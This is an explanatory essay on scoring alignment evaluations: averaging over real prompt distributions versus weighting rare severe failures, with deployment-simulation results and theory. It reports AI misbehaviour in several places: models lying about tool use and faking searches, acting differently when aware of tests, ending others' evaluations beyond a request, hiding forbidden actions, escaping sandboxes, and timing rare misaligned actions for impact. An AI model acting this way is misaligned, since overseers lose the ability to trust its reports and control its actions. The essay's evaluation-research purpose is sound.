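# Should alignment evaluations average over prompts or weight the worst cases?

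## What is averaged when a model is scored over prompts?

An alignment evaluation tests how an AI model behaves, such as whether it refuses to help with a crime, tells its user the truth, and stays within its permissions. For a language model, evaluators collect answers to hundreds or thousands of prompts, the texts to which the model responds. They grade the answers and combine the grades into a result that can decide whether a developer releases the model. Evaluators usually average the grades, but they can instead use the same grades to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, even when those are very rare.

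### From a prompt to a loss

The probabilities with which evaluators draw prompts form a *prompt distribution*. Real use has its own prompt distribution, which depends on what people type and may differ from the evaluators'. The model composes its answer piece by piece and picks each piece partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt one time and comply with the same prompt another time. A grader, now often another language model with written instructions, reads the answer and assigns a *loss*, a number for how bad the answer is, where 0 is harmless and larger is worse. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used this method at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their grader looked only at the model's last reply in a conversation and marked whether it showed a given kind of misbehaviour. They tracked 20 kinds, including sexual content and deceiving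 the user about the use of tools.

A *severity scale* assigns a loss number to each kind of harm. Most evaluations use the simplest scale, 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure, on which an insult gets the same loss as working instructions for a nerve agent. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test prompts with a scoring rule) and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

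A finer scale requires choosing a number for each level. For a demonstration benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers, Yu and colleagues took four levels of severity, 0 to 3, from a clinical assessment tool and had experts convert them into 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The most severe scenario therefore counts ten times as much as the mildest one above zero, whereas it would have counted three times as much with the raw levels.

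The loss also depends on whether the grader sees the model's response or a filter's. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark built from AI legislation, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 reached perfect scores only because filters blocked the prompts before the models read them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety tests run without such safeguards, to score the model alone. Testing with or without filters is reasonable, but the resulting scores measure different things.

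### Two sources of chance

Chance affects both which prompt arrives and which answer the model samples. The second is easy to overlook because many safety tests sample one answer per prompt and record it as the model's behaviour. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four open models 876 harmful requests from two test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered each request twenty times, five times at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). At the highest temperature, 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of the requests, depending on the model, got different verdicts across the five tries. Some of this variation comes from the grader, since 5 to 12% of the verdicts flipped even at temperature 0, where the model should give nearly the same answer every time. The models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry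 over to the largest systems.

A single try at a prompt shows only a pass or a failure, so it can't measure the *prompt failure probability*, which is the chance that one sampled answer to that prompt is a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability. Evaluators can estimate it directly by sampling many answers to the same prompt and counting the failures. One of Larsen's prompts, a request for a copyrighted passage, drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones in twenty tries at various temperatures. The estimate is 15% if only full compliance counts as a failure, and 50% if partial answers count too. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts that look safe in a single try have a small but nonzero failure probability, often below 1%.

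Statisticians have a standard way to keep the two sources apart. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as draws from a much larger population that nobody sees, and splits the score on each question into the question's own mean and a random remainder. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, writes the corresponding split of the variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A(x,\epsilon)] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

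Here $x$ is the prompt, $\epsilon$ the randomness in sampling the answer, and $A$ the model's score. The first term on the right measures how much scores differ between prompts, and the second how much they differ, on average, between answers to the same prompt. Sampling more answers per prompt reduces the second term's effect on the final score, but only adding prompts reduces the first's. Miller considers pass/fail scores on questions whose difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. The terms are then 1/12 and 1/6, so if the model answers each question once, two thirds of the variance comes from sampling answers.

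Confusing the share of prompts with the share of answers can change what a published rate means. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses a figure from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which gave an answer more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts, or 1.2%. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to every prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were bad. If one bad answer in five was enough to count against a prompt, the share of bad answers lies between 0.24% and 1.2%. As Kaur points out, users receive answers, so a claim about real use needs the share of bad answers.

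### The weights behind the average

Now take the expected loss on each prompt, and average over prompts so that each counts in proportion to how often it occurs in use:

$$\bar{L}(M) = \sum_x P(x)\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(x)}\big[\ell(x,y)\big]$$

The *prevalence-weighted average* $\bar{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(\cdot \mid x)}[\ell(x,y)]$ is the expected loss on one request picked at random from everything people send. Here $P(x)$ is the share of prompt $x$ in real use, $y$ is an answer that model $M$ samples for $x$, and $\ell(x,y)$ is the loss of that answer. If the loss is 1 for a failing answer and 0 for a passing one, the inner expectation is the probability that the model fails on prompt $x$, and $\bar{L}$ is the fraction of all answers that fail.

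Nobody can write down $P(x)$ for every prompt, but a random sample of real requests already has the right weights. OpenAI gets such a sample by having a new model answer conversations that users had with an older one.

A hand-built benchmark has no such sample. Its score is also an average, but over a different distribution, usually written $Q$, in which each prompt counts once and each category counts in proportion to its number of prompts. The reasons for those numbers vary. One much-used subset of SafetyBench, a Chinese multiple-choice test, has 300 questions in each of seven categories because its makers had to work within the filters and rate limits of commercial models. The mix in *AIR-BENCH Live* follows the volume of AI legislation, with 17 of its 31 legal clauses coming from the United States, ten of them from a single document by the standards agency NIST. The main safety benchmarks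 in the GPT-6 Astra card consist of cases that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that its error rates there "are not representative of average production traffic". Each of these designs has its use; hard cases, for example, still separate models that all pass the easy ones. But none of the resulting averages estimates how often something goes wrong in use.

In principle, $P$ and $Q$ can be arbitrarily far apart. Kaur gives the simplest argument. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that users send almost all the time and the benchmark almost never includes. The model will get a near-perfect benchmark score and fail nearly every user. A clean result on $Q$ therefore does not limit the failure rate under $P$ without a further assumption relating the two. Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times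 as similar to one another as to the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use. The benchmarks may still resemble what real attackers type, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle this.

Yu and colleagues show what the weights do to actual scores. They took refusal rates from AIR 2024, the predecessor of *AIR-BENCH Live*, and multiplied each failure rate by the category's share in WildChat, a public collection of about a million real chatbot conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, the figures are these:

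| Category | Benchmark prompts not refused | Share of real use | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 0.007% |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 0.12% |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1.15% |

Sexual content and violence have similar figures in the first column but differ almost tenfold in the last. With equal weights, sexual content makes up just under half of the model's total failures across the four categories. With real-use weights, it makes up 90%, and self-harm's share falls to almost zero.

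Yu and colleagues remark that this reweighting doesn't change the ranking of models. The ranking cannot change within one category, because every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but it can change when the categories are added up, and in their data it does. When the four categories are weighted equally, Claude 3 Opus does better, failing to refuse 14.9% of the time against 17.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. When they are weighted by real use, Llama does better, with a total of 1.4% against 2.0% for Opus, because it refused more of the sexual requests, which are the common ones.

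These products are rough. They assume that a real request is as likely to make the model fail as a benchmark prompt in the same category, which is doubtful, and Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat is a biased sample of users. Still, two averages of the same graded answers can rank models differently solely because they weight the categories differently.

### Models A and B

Suppose the evaluators know the real prompt distribution and have a severity scale they trust. Two hypothetical models are being considered for release. Model A gives an answer with a loss of 1 on 2% of prompts, and Model B gives an answer with a loss of 150 on 0.01% of prompts. Both have a loss of 0 on all other prompts. Each model always answers a given prompt the same way, which removes the second source of chance.

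The prevalence-weighted averages are

$$\bar{L}(A) = 0.02 \times 1 = 0.02, \qquad \bar{L}(B) = 0.0001 \times 150 = 0.015.$$

B is the better model on average. Over a million prompts, A produces 20,000 bad answers with a total loss of 20,000, and B produces 100 with a total loss of 15,000. But A is better if we compare each model's single worst answer, which has a loss of 1 for A and 150 for B.

The first verdict depends heavily on the severity scale. A fails 200 times as often as B, so B has the lower average as long as one of its failures counts for less than 200 of A's. B wins at 150 and would lose at 250. On the pass/fail scale that most benchmarks use, A's average would be 200 times B's. The second verdict does not depend on frequency. B would look just as bad if it failed on one prompt in a billion, so a developer who judged by the single worst prompt would have no reason to make a terrible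 failure rarer unless they could eliminate it.

An evaluator can choose a measure between the average and the maximum by averaging over only the worst answers, say the worst tenth or the worst hundredth. If the fraction includes every answer, the result is the ordinary average, and as the fraction shrinks, the result approaches the maximum. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, works this way.

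Another way is to draw prompts in batches and look at the worst answer in each batch. With one prompt per batch, the expected worst loss is just the average loss. Model B has the lower expected worst loss for batches of up to 31 prompts, and model A has the lower one from 32 on. OpenAI's card uses a similar measure for attacks on the model, in which the model succeeds only if it stays safe in all *n* attempts. The arithmetic doesn't determine how large the batch should be, or how small the worst part should be.

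Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) complain in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a high mean score hides rare but severe failures. Model B's average does include such failures. Each counts for 150, and together they make up the whole average. Someone who still prefers model A must think they should count for more. But if 150 already expresses how bad one of those answers is, what reason could there be to give it more weight?

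## Why average over the prompts people really send?

There is no reason to give Model B's failures more weight if total harm is the sum of the harm from each conversation. A developer who expects $N$ conversations with an average loss of $\bar{L}$ should expect a total loss of $N\bar{L}$. This holds even if the failures come in clusters, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The model with the lowest average loss therefore has the lowest expected total harm, and a developer who ranks models by any other rule will sometimes choose one that does more harm.

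The harm people actually suffer can differ a lot from the expected harm when there are few conversations. Suppose Models A and B each answer 10,000 independently drawn prompts. A's total loss will be close to 200. B will fail once on average, but about one time in four it will fail at least twice. Its loss will then be 300 or more, so it will do more harm than A. Over a million prompts, the chance that B does more harm than A is less than one in a thousand. A popular chatbot answers far more prompts than that, so luck has little effect on the comparison.

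If ten thousand users each get a wrong answer about a train time, the total harm is about ten thousand times the harm to one user. Irreversible harms don't add up this way, because one failure can change the value of everything that comes after it.

An average is also easy to take apart. If $P(c)$ is the share of real prompts in category $c$ and $\bar{L}_c$ is the average loss within that category, then

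$$\bar{L} = \sum_c P(c)\,\bar{L}_c.$$

Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.01 on chat and 0.05 on coding. If 80% of its use is chat and 20% is coding, its overall average loss is 0.018. If coding grows to 40% of use, the average rises to 0.026. The developer can calculate this without running another test, provided that the prompts within each category stay much the same.

A drop in the total can also hide a rise in one kind of misbehaviour. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had it redo 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, against 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks. But it received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

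Developers can check an average over real use, estimated before release, by later grading a random sample of what the model did. A score on deliberately hard prompts doesn't predict any particular rate in use, so later results can't show it to be wrong. Williams and colleagues want safety evaluations to be "forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses".

### When no single decision matters much

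The decisions of an AI system can affect one another, so it isn't obvious that their harms add up. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a setting in which average performance is still enough. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the average behaviour matters, taken over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. A situation is low-stakes only if, among other things, AI systems can't corrupt their own training quickly or seize resources from humans.

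The formal version has a system that receives inputs $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and gives outputs $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference that the choice of a single output can make to $U_t$. Let $k$ be the delay in learning, counted in decisions, so that developers can train on everything up to step $t$ before the system makes decision $t+k$. The low-stakes goal is to end up with a total utility within

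$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

of what an aligned system would have achieved. The $O$ means "up to a constant factor".

The argument is easiest to follow for $k=1$. Write $y^*_t$ for the output an aligned system would give at step $t$. Giving output $y_t$ and behaving well from then on is the same as arriving at step $t+1$ and giving the aligned output there, so $U_{t+1}(y^*_{t+1}) = U_t(y_t)$. If we add up the shortfalls at each step, all the terms in the middle cancel:

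$$U_1(y^*_1) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\big].$$

The left side is the total utility lost by using this system instead of an aligned one, and the right side is a sum with one term per decision. The decisions can influence each other to any extent, because each $U_t$ already includes the later effects.

Developers can now train the system on these terms as the decisions arrive. For convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, where any local minimum is also the global minimum), stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, keeps the total shortfall, called the *regret*, to the order of $\rho\sqrt{T}$. A longer delay multiplies this bound by $k$. The total grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the shortfall per decision shrinks. With $\rho = 1$ and $k = 100$, ignoring the constant, the bound is 0.1 per decision after a million decisions and 0.01 after a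 hundred million.

So the developers don't have to find every tricky prompt in advance. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining on the new inputs corrects it, and by assumption the mistakes made in the meantime do little harm. This applies to Model B if its losses are accurate and its developer can retrain it in time. Its worst answer has a loss of 150, which is 1% of its expected loss over a million prompts.

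Christiano acknowledges gaps in the argument. The losses of neural networks aren't convex, so the bound is an educated guess for them, and nobody can compute $U_t$ exactly. The bound is also useless unless $\rho k$, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Christiano did not expect the real world to meet this condition. He meant the low-stakes case as one half of the alignment problem, with catastrophes as the other. Even the low-stakes case isn't safe, since a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps that nobody understands.

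Christiano's system learns from decisions as they come in. Before a release, though, evaluators need to know how the model will handle prompts that nobody has sent yet. Recent prompts from real users are the closest substitute they have.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues call their method Deployment Simulation. They pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model and delete everything after each chosen message. The new model then writes the next answer. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. They then freeze the grader's instructions and take the share of answers flagged in each category as the forecast. After release, they run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the results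 with the forecast.

The sample contains about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four "Thinking" models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. The sample leaves out business customers, users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with attached files, so it represents only part of real use. Eleven of the 20 categories cover forbidden or harmful content, and the other nine mostly cover misaligned behaviour.

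Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first was that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. For the second, they took scores on Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of real prompts that earlier models had answered badly, and converted the scores into rates using the record of previous models. This second forecast covered only nine categories of forbidden content.

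The researchers registered three hypotheses in advance for GPT-5.4. The main one, that the simulation would beat the no-change forecast, failed. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its mean score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The second was that the simulation would beat the forecast from Challenging Prompts. It did so in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but only after the researchers had seen the outcomes and corrected an error that had handicapped the rival forecast, so they don't treat the result as confirmation. The third, that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of answers, held up, assuming the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample.

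The forecasts were also not all made before release. Williams and colleagues filed a first set on March 6, 2026, then improved the simulation and filed a second on April 20, when GPT-5.4 was already out. They first looked at the outcomes on April 21.

Some of the rates, per 100,000 answers, show why the first hypothesis failed:

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
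|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The registered score measures how surprising the observed counts would be if the forecast were true, and common categories influence it most. The simulation predicted the jump in lying about tools almost exactly, but it badly underestimated fabricated facts. Without the fabricated-facts category, its mean score would have been better than the no-change forecast's, so the result depends heavily on one category. The hypothesis still fails, because researchers register hypotheses so that they can't drop an awkward category later.

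The no-change forecast is also hard to beat when little changes, and many rates barely moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation came closer than that forecast in eight of the eleven categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less.

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care most about whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more common. Over three releases, both methods made a prediction in 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so the set could not show any change, while the rate in real use rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, help with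 violent crime fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 answers in real use, but the failure rate on the challenging prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%.

The simulation's one miss was serious. It predicted that sexual content, the most common kind of forbidden content in most of these releases, would fall with GPT-5.2, but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. If we also count the small changes, the simulation's lead narrows to 20 correct out of 27, against 16.

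OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are. The rates run from less than one to several hundred per 100,000, so a forecaster who only knew which kinds of misbehaviour are common would also get a high correlation. The median error is more informative. It was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 7.

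The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that the prompts were right and only the simulated environment could be wrong. Most of the large errors remained. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the real product's, a difference they have since fixed.

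Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and networks. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI staff. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. At first the judge chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the model simulating the tools had access to the original conversation, the code as it had stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only network services.

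OpenAI has used the method on later releases, but could fairly check only some of its forecasts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted more severe misbehaviour in coding than with GPT-5.5, and saw an increase of similar size when its staff used the model. It could not fairly check its earlier ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much.

### Prompts that do not look like a test

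Realistic prompts also make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. Models can often tell, and OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its scores will overstate how well it behaves in real use, however the prompts are weighted.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to read conversations and classify each as real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. For standard tests, which included coding, mathematics and alignment tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

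A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it. They found such thoughts in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones, but in 62% and 76% of answers in their two groups of alignment tests. Unexpected events such as tool errors can make a model suspect a test even in real use.

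The match has been less close for newer models on longer tasks. In the replayed Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 9.6% of the time, against 0.76% in the original traffic. Part of the gap may come from Astra, since other models produced the original traffic and Sol reached only 2.8% on the same replayed tasks. OpenAI checked whether this awareness explained Astra's better behaviour by excluding every task on which either model had mentioned being evaluated. Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. However, this check can remove only the suspicions that a model writes down, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's did.

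### What outsiders can do without the logs

Only developers have recent conversations with their own products. Outsiders can use WildChat, whose users agreed to publish their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three of their models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 64% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

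Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65. WildChat prompts also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, though the behavior did not exist when people wrote those prompts. But for six categories involving tool use, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat is of little use for those categories. Two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% are just a greeting.

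A public set of prompts also lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and had GPT-5.4 check each answer for misalignment. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial scenarios about high-stakes misbehaviour, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of these models. Ordinary prompts may therefore reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. But Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that common, fairly mild failures may dominate Petri's overall score, in which case we can learn little about severe failures from the agreement. They could not tell which explanation is right. GPT-5.4 might also have favoured OpenAI's own models. Repeating the test with o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule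 out bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### Shifting traffic, fallible graders and rare failures

Even OpenAI's own data comes from past conversations, and people change what they ask when a product gains a tool, when something is in the news, or when the school year starts. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for the same model than from one model to the next, although changes to the product during those weeks may explain some of the weekly variation. Using more recent conversations would probably help. If only the mix of categories shifts, a developer can reweight the old results, but this doesn't work for a kind of use that didn't exist before.

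Task length also matters. The ChatGPT simulation replaces a single answer, so it cannot show how a user would react to the new answer or what the model would do next. Early experiments with several turns did not improve the forecasts. Simulating more turns may help for agents that work for hours, and OpenAI says elsewhere that evaluations should match real tasks in both length and kind.

The grader is a more awkward problem, because the check after release uses the same one. If it misses half of all lies about tools, the forecast and the measured rate in real use will both be half the true rate, so they will match. A good match therefore shows that the researchers can predict what their grader will flag, but they need separate evidence that it flags the right things. For the misaligned behaviours, the grader also reads the model's reasoning, and it may miss more if future models' reasoning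 reveals less. The forecasts also lack a severity scale, which a developer would need to combine 110 cases of sexual content and five of extremism into one average loss.

Rare failures are the hardest to measure by sampling real conversations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. Model B's failures, at one in 10,000, would appear about 100 times in the same sample. But if the rarer failure had a loss of 150,000, it would add 0.015 to the true average, exactly as much as all of B's failures, and nine times out of ten the evaluators would estimate that contribution as zero. In its own experiments, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately oversampling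 risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but this would still miss failures that old conversations cannot provoke, such as those that depend on an ability the earlier model lacked. For these, OpenAI still relies on targeted tests and on people who try to make the model fail.

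## When does the average leave out what matters?

The case for averaging depends on three assumptions: harms add up, nobody picks prompts to make the model fail, and future use resembles past use. When the stakes are high, any of these assumptions can be false.

### Failures that cannot be undone

Christiano, who treats catastrophes as half of the alignment problem, defined them in 2016 as events so bad that we aren't willing to let them happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

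In his formal model, an AI system goes through a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the system observed and did. During training, a judge can label any transcript as catastrophic, but should do so only if the system made a terrible decision in a situation we could fairly expect it to handle. In real use, a single catastrophic transcript means the system has failed. Its performance therefore consists of two numbers, the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs. The goal is to earn as much reward as the best system that never makes a catastrophic decision.

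Christiano never adds the two numbers together, so no amount of good service makes up for a catastrophe. But he assumes that some system can avoid catastrophe in any environment. That is a strong assumption if the judge looks only at outcomes, since some environments produce a terrible outcome no matter how the system acts.

An average can mislead when a single failure would prevent all later conversations. Suppose each conversation does one unit of good but has a one-in-a-million chance of ending the service forever. An evaluator who counts that failure as one lost conversation expects to lose 10 units over 10 million conversations. But the service will last about a million conversations on average, so the expected loss is about nine million units.

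The mistake is in the loss assigned to a failure, though, not in the averaging. A failure destroys the value of all the conversations that would have followed, and the expected total is correct if evaluators count that value as the loss. The loss then depends on how much is at stake when the failure happens, so a severity scale with one fixed number per kind of harm can't represent it.

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that the worse and less reversible a failure would be, the stronger the evidence of safety should be. Commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't propose that figure for AI, because nobody has the accident records or the well-defined list of failures that would make it meaningful. The argument is a good reason to require more evidence before a release, but evaluators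 can't use it to rank two models on the evidence they have.

### When someone is looking for the failure

An attacker doesn't draw prompts at random. Suppose that one request in a thousand comes from someone who knows exactly which prompts make the model fail, and that the rest are ordinary. The averages for Models A and B become

$$\bar{L}(A) = 0.999 \times 0.02 + 0.001 \times 1 \approx 0.021,$$
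$$\bar{L}(B) = 0.999 \times 0.015 + 0.001 \times 150 \approx 0.165.$$

B was slightly better than A and is now about eight times worse, because attackers send 0.1% of its prompts but cause 91% of its loss. Making B's failures rarer in ordinary use would barely help, since its loss now depends mainly on how hard those failures are for attackers to find.

The result is still an average, but the prompt distribution now depends on the model. Attackers look for weaknesses in the model they face, so conversations with an old model contain attacks aimed at that model. If evaluators replay them on a new model, they may see it resist every attack and learn little about the attacks people will try on it.

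In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst that people often confuse. One is that something may be optimising against you. In that case, you aren't safe just because only a tiny share of the possible actions would be disastrous, since your opponent is searching for those actions. Shlegeris imagines ten smart people checking an unaligned AI's plans for hidden traps. The AI will probably find a harmful plan that they miss.

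Training may produce a dangerous model because many of the models it could produce are dangerous, but it doesn't select them for being dangerous, as an opponent would. If half of the possible models were safe, the developer would have an even chance of getting a safe one. The frequency of bad cases therefore matters here, and an average measures that frequency.

Researchers also assume the worst to find general solutions. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, since a method that works then will also work when nobody is reading. Other researchers concentrate on bad scenarios because they expect their work to make the most difference there. Shlegeris also describes people who try to prevent a long list of unlikely failures because one of them may well happen. If 100 independent failures each have a probability of 0.1%, the chance of at least one is about 9.5%.

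An evaluator can have all of these habits without giving the worst cases extra weight. The cryptographer's habit and the search for impact are ways of choosing what to work on, and an ordinary expected loss already adds up many small risks. A failure's frequency in ordinary use is a poor guide to the harm it will do only when an opponent is trying to cause it.

The opponent could also be the model, if it picks its moments. In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company considers rare misaligned actions that might occur reliably in just those contexts where they would have a large effect. It expects this combination to be rare but possible. Let $p(x)$ be the prompt failure probability and $s(x)$ the severity of a failure on prompt $x$. Then

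$$\mathbb{E}[p\,s] = \mathbb{E}[p]\;\mathbb{E}[s] + \operatorname{Cov}(p,s).$$

Evaluators who multiply a model's overall failure rate by the average severity of a failure ignore the covariance between failure and severity. Suppose a failure has a severity of 1,000 on 0.1% of tasks and 1 on the rest, and the model fails on 0.1% of tasks overall. If its failures are unrelated to severity, the average loss is about 0.002 per task. If it fails on exactly the high-severity tasks, the average loss is 1, about 500 times as much, even though the failure rate is the same.

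### Situations that past traffic does not contain

Before Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview as an agent in early 2026, a team had 24 hours to test it for misalignment. One of about a dozen tests replayed a week of real prompts from the company's own coding agents. The team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff used the model under monitoring. The automated tests did not imitate very long sessions well, and the worst behaviour was too rare to show up in a small number of transcripts.

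Staff eventually saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation, and it ended all the similar evaluations that other people were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, earlier versions took actions they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them.

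By most averages, Mythos Preview was an improvement. Anthropic described it as the best-aligned model it had released on essentially every dimension it could measure, with less than half as much deceptive behaviour as Claude Opus 4.6. But the company also believes that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any of its models so far. Reckless and destructive actions had become rarer, but their consequences tended to be more dramatic. Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. Its risk update rates the overall risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

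If failures become half as common and three times as harmful, the expected loss rises by half, while a pass/fail average shows a 50% improvement. Anthropic gives no severity numbers, so nobody can do this calculation for Mythos Preview. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2, a later model, is better than its predecessor at finding software vulnerabilities and less prone to break out of closed test environments. The lower escape rate doesn't show whether the expected harm fell, because an escape by a more capable model could do more damage.

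People give a more capable model harder work and supervise it less. Conversations with the previous model therefore contain only the easier tasks, so they can't be used to test how the new model handles the harder ones.

Deliberate searches for failures help, but they have limits. In 2018 Christiano imagined that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. A year of searching would then reach the 24th failure, and a second year would add only one more. The world is far more varied than any test programme, so systems will fail in ways that testers never find. Christiano hopes to avoid the worst cases by pursuing a narrower goal. He accepts that a system will sometimes blunder when it meets something new, but he wants to rule out cases in which it stays competent while working towards a goal nobody intended.

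### Raising the severity instead

A defender of the average can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the problem is in the inputs, not in averaging itself. If an irreversible failure does more harm than the severity scale allows, the evaluation should assign it a higher loss. If attackers will target the model's weaknesses, or people will give the new model new kinds of work, the prompt distribution should include those prompts.

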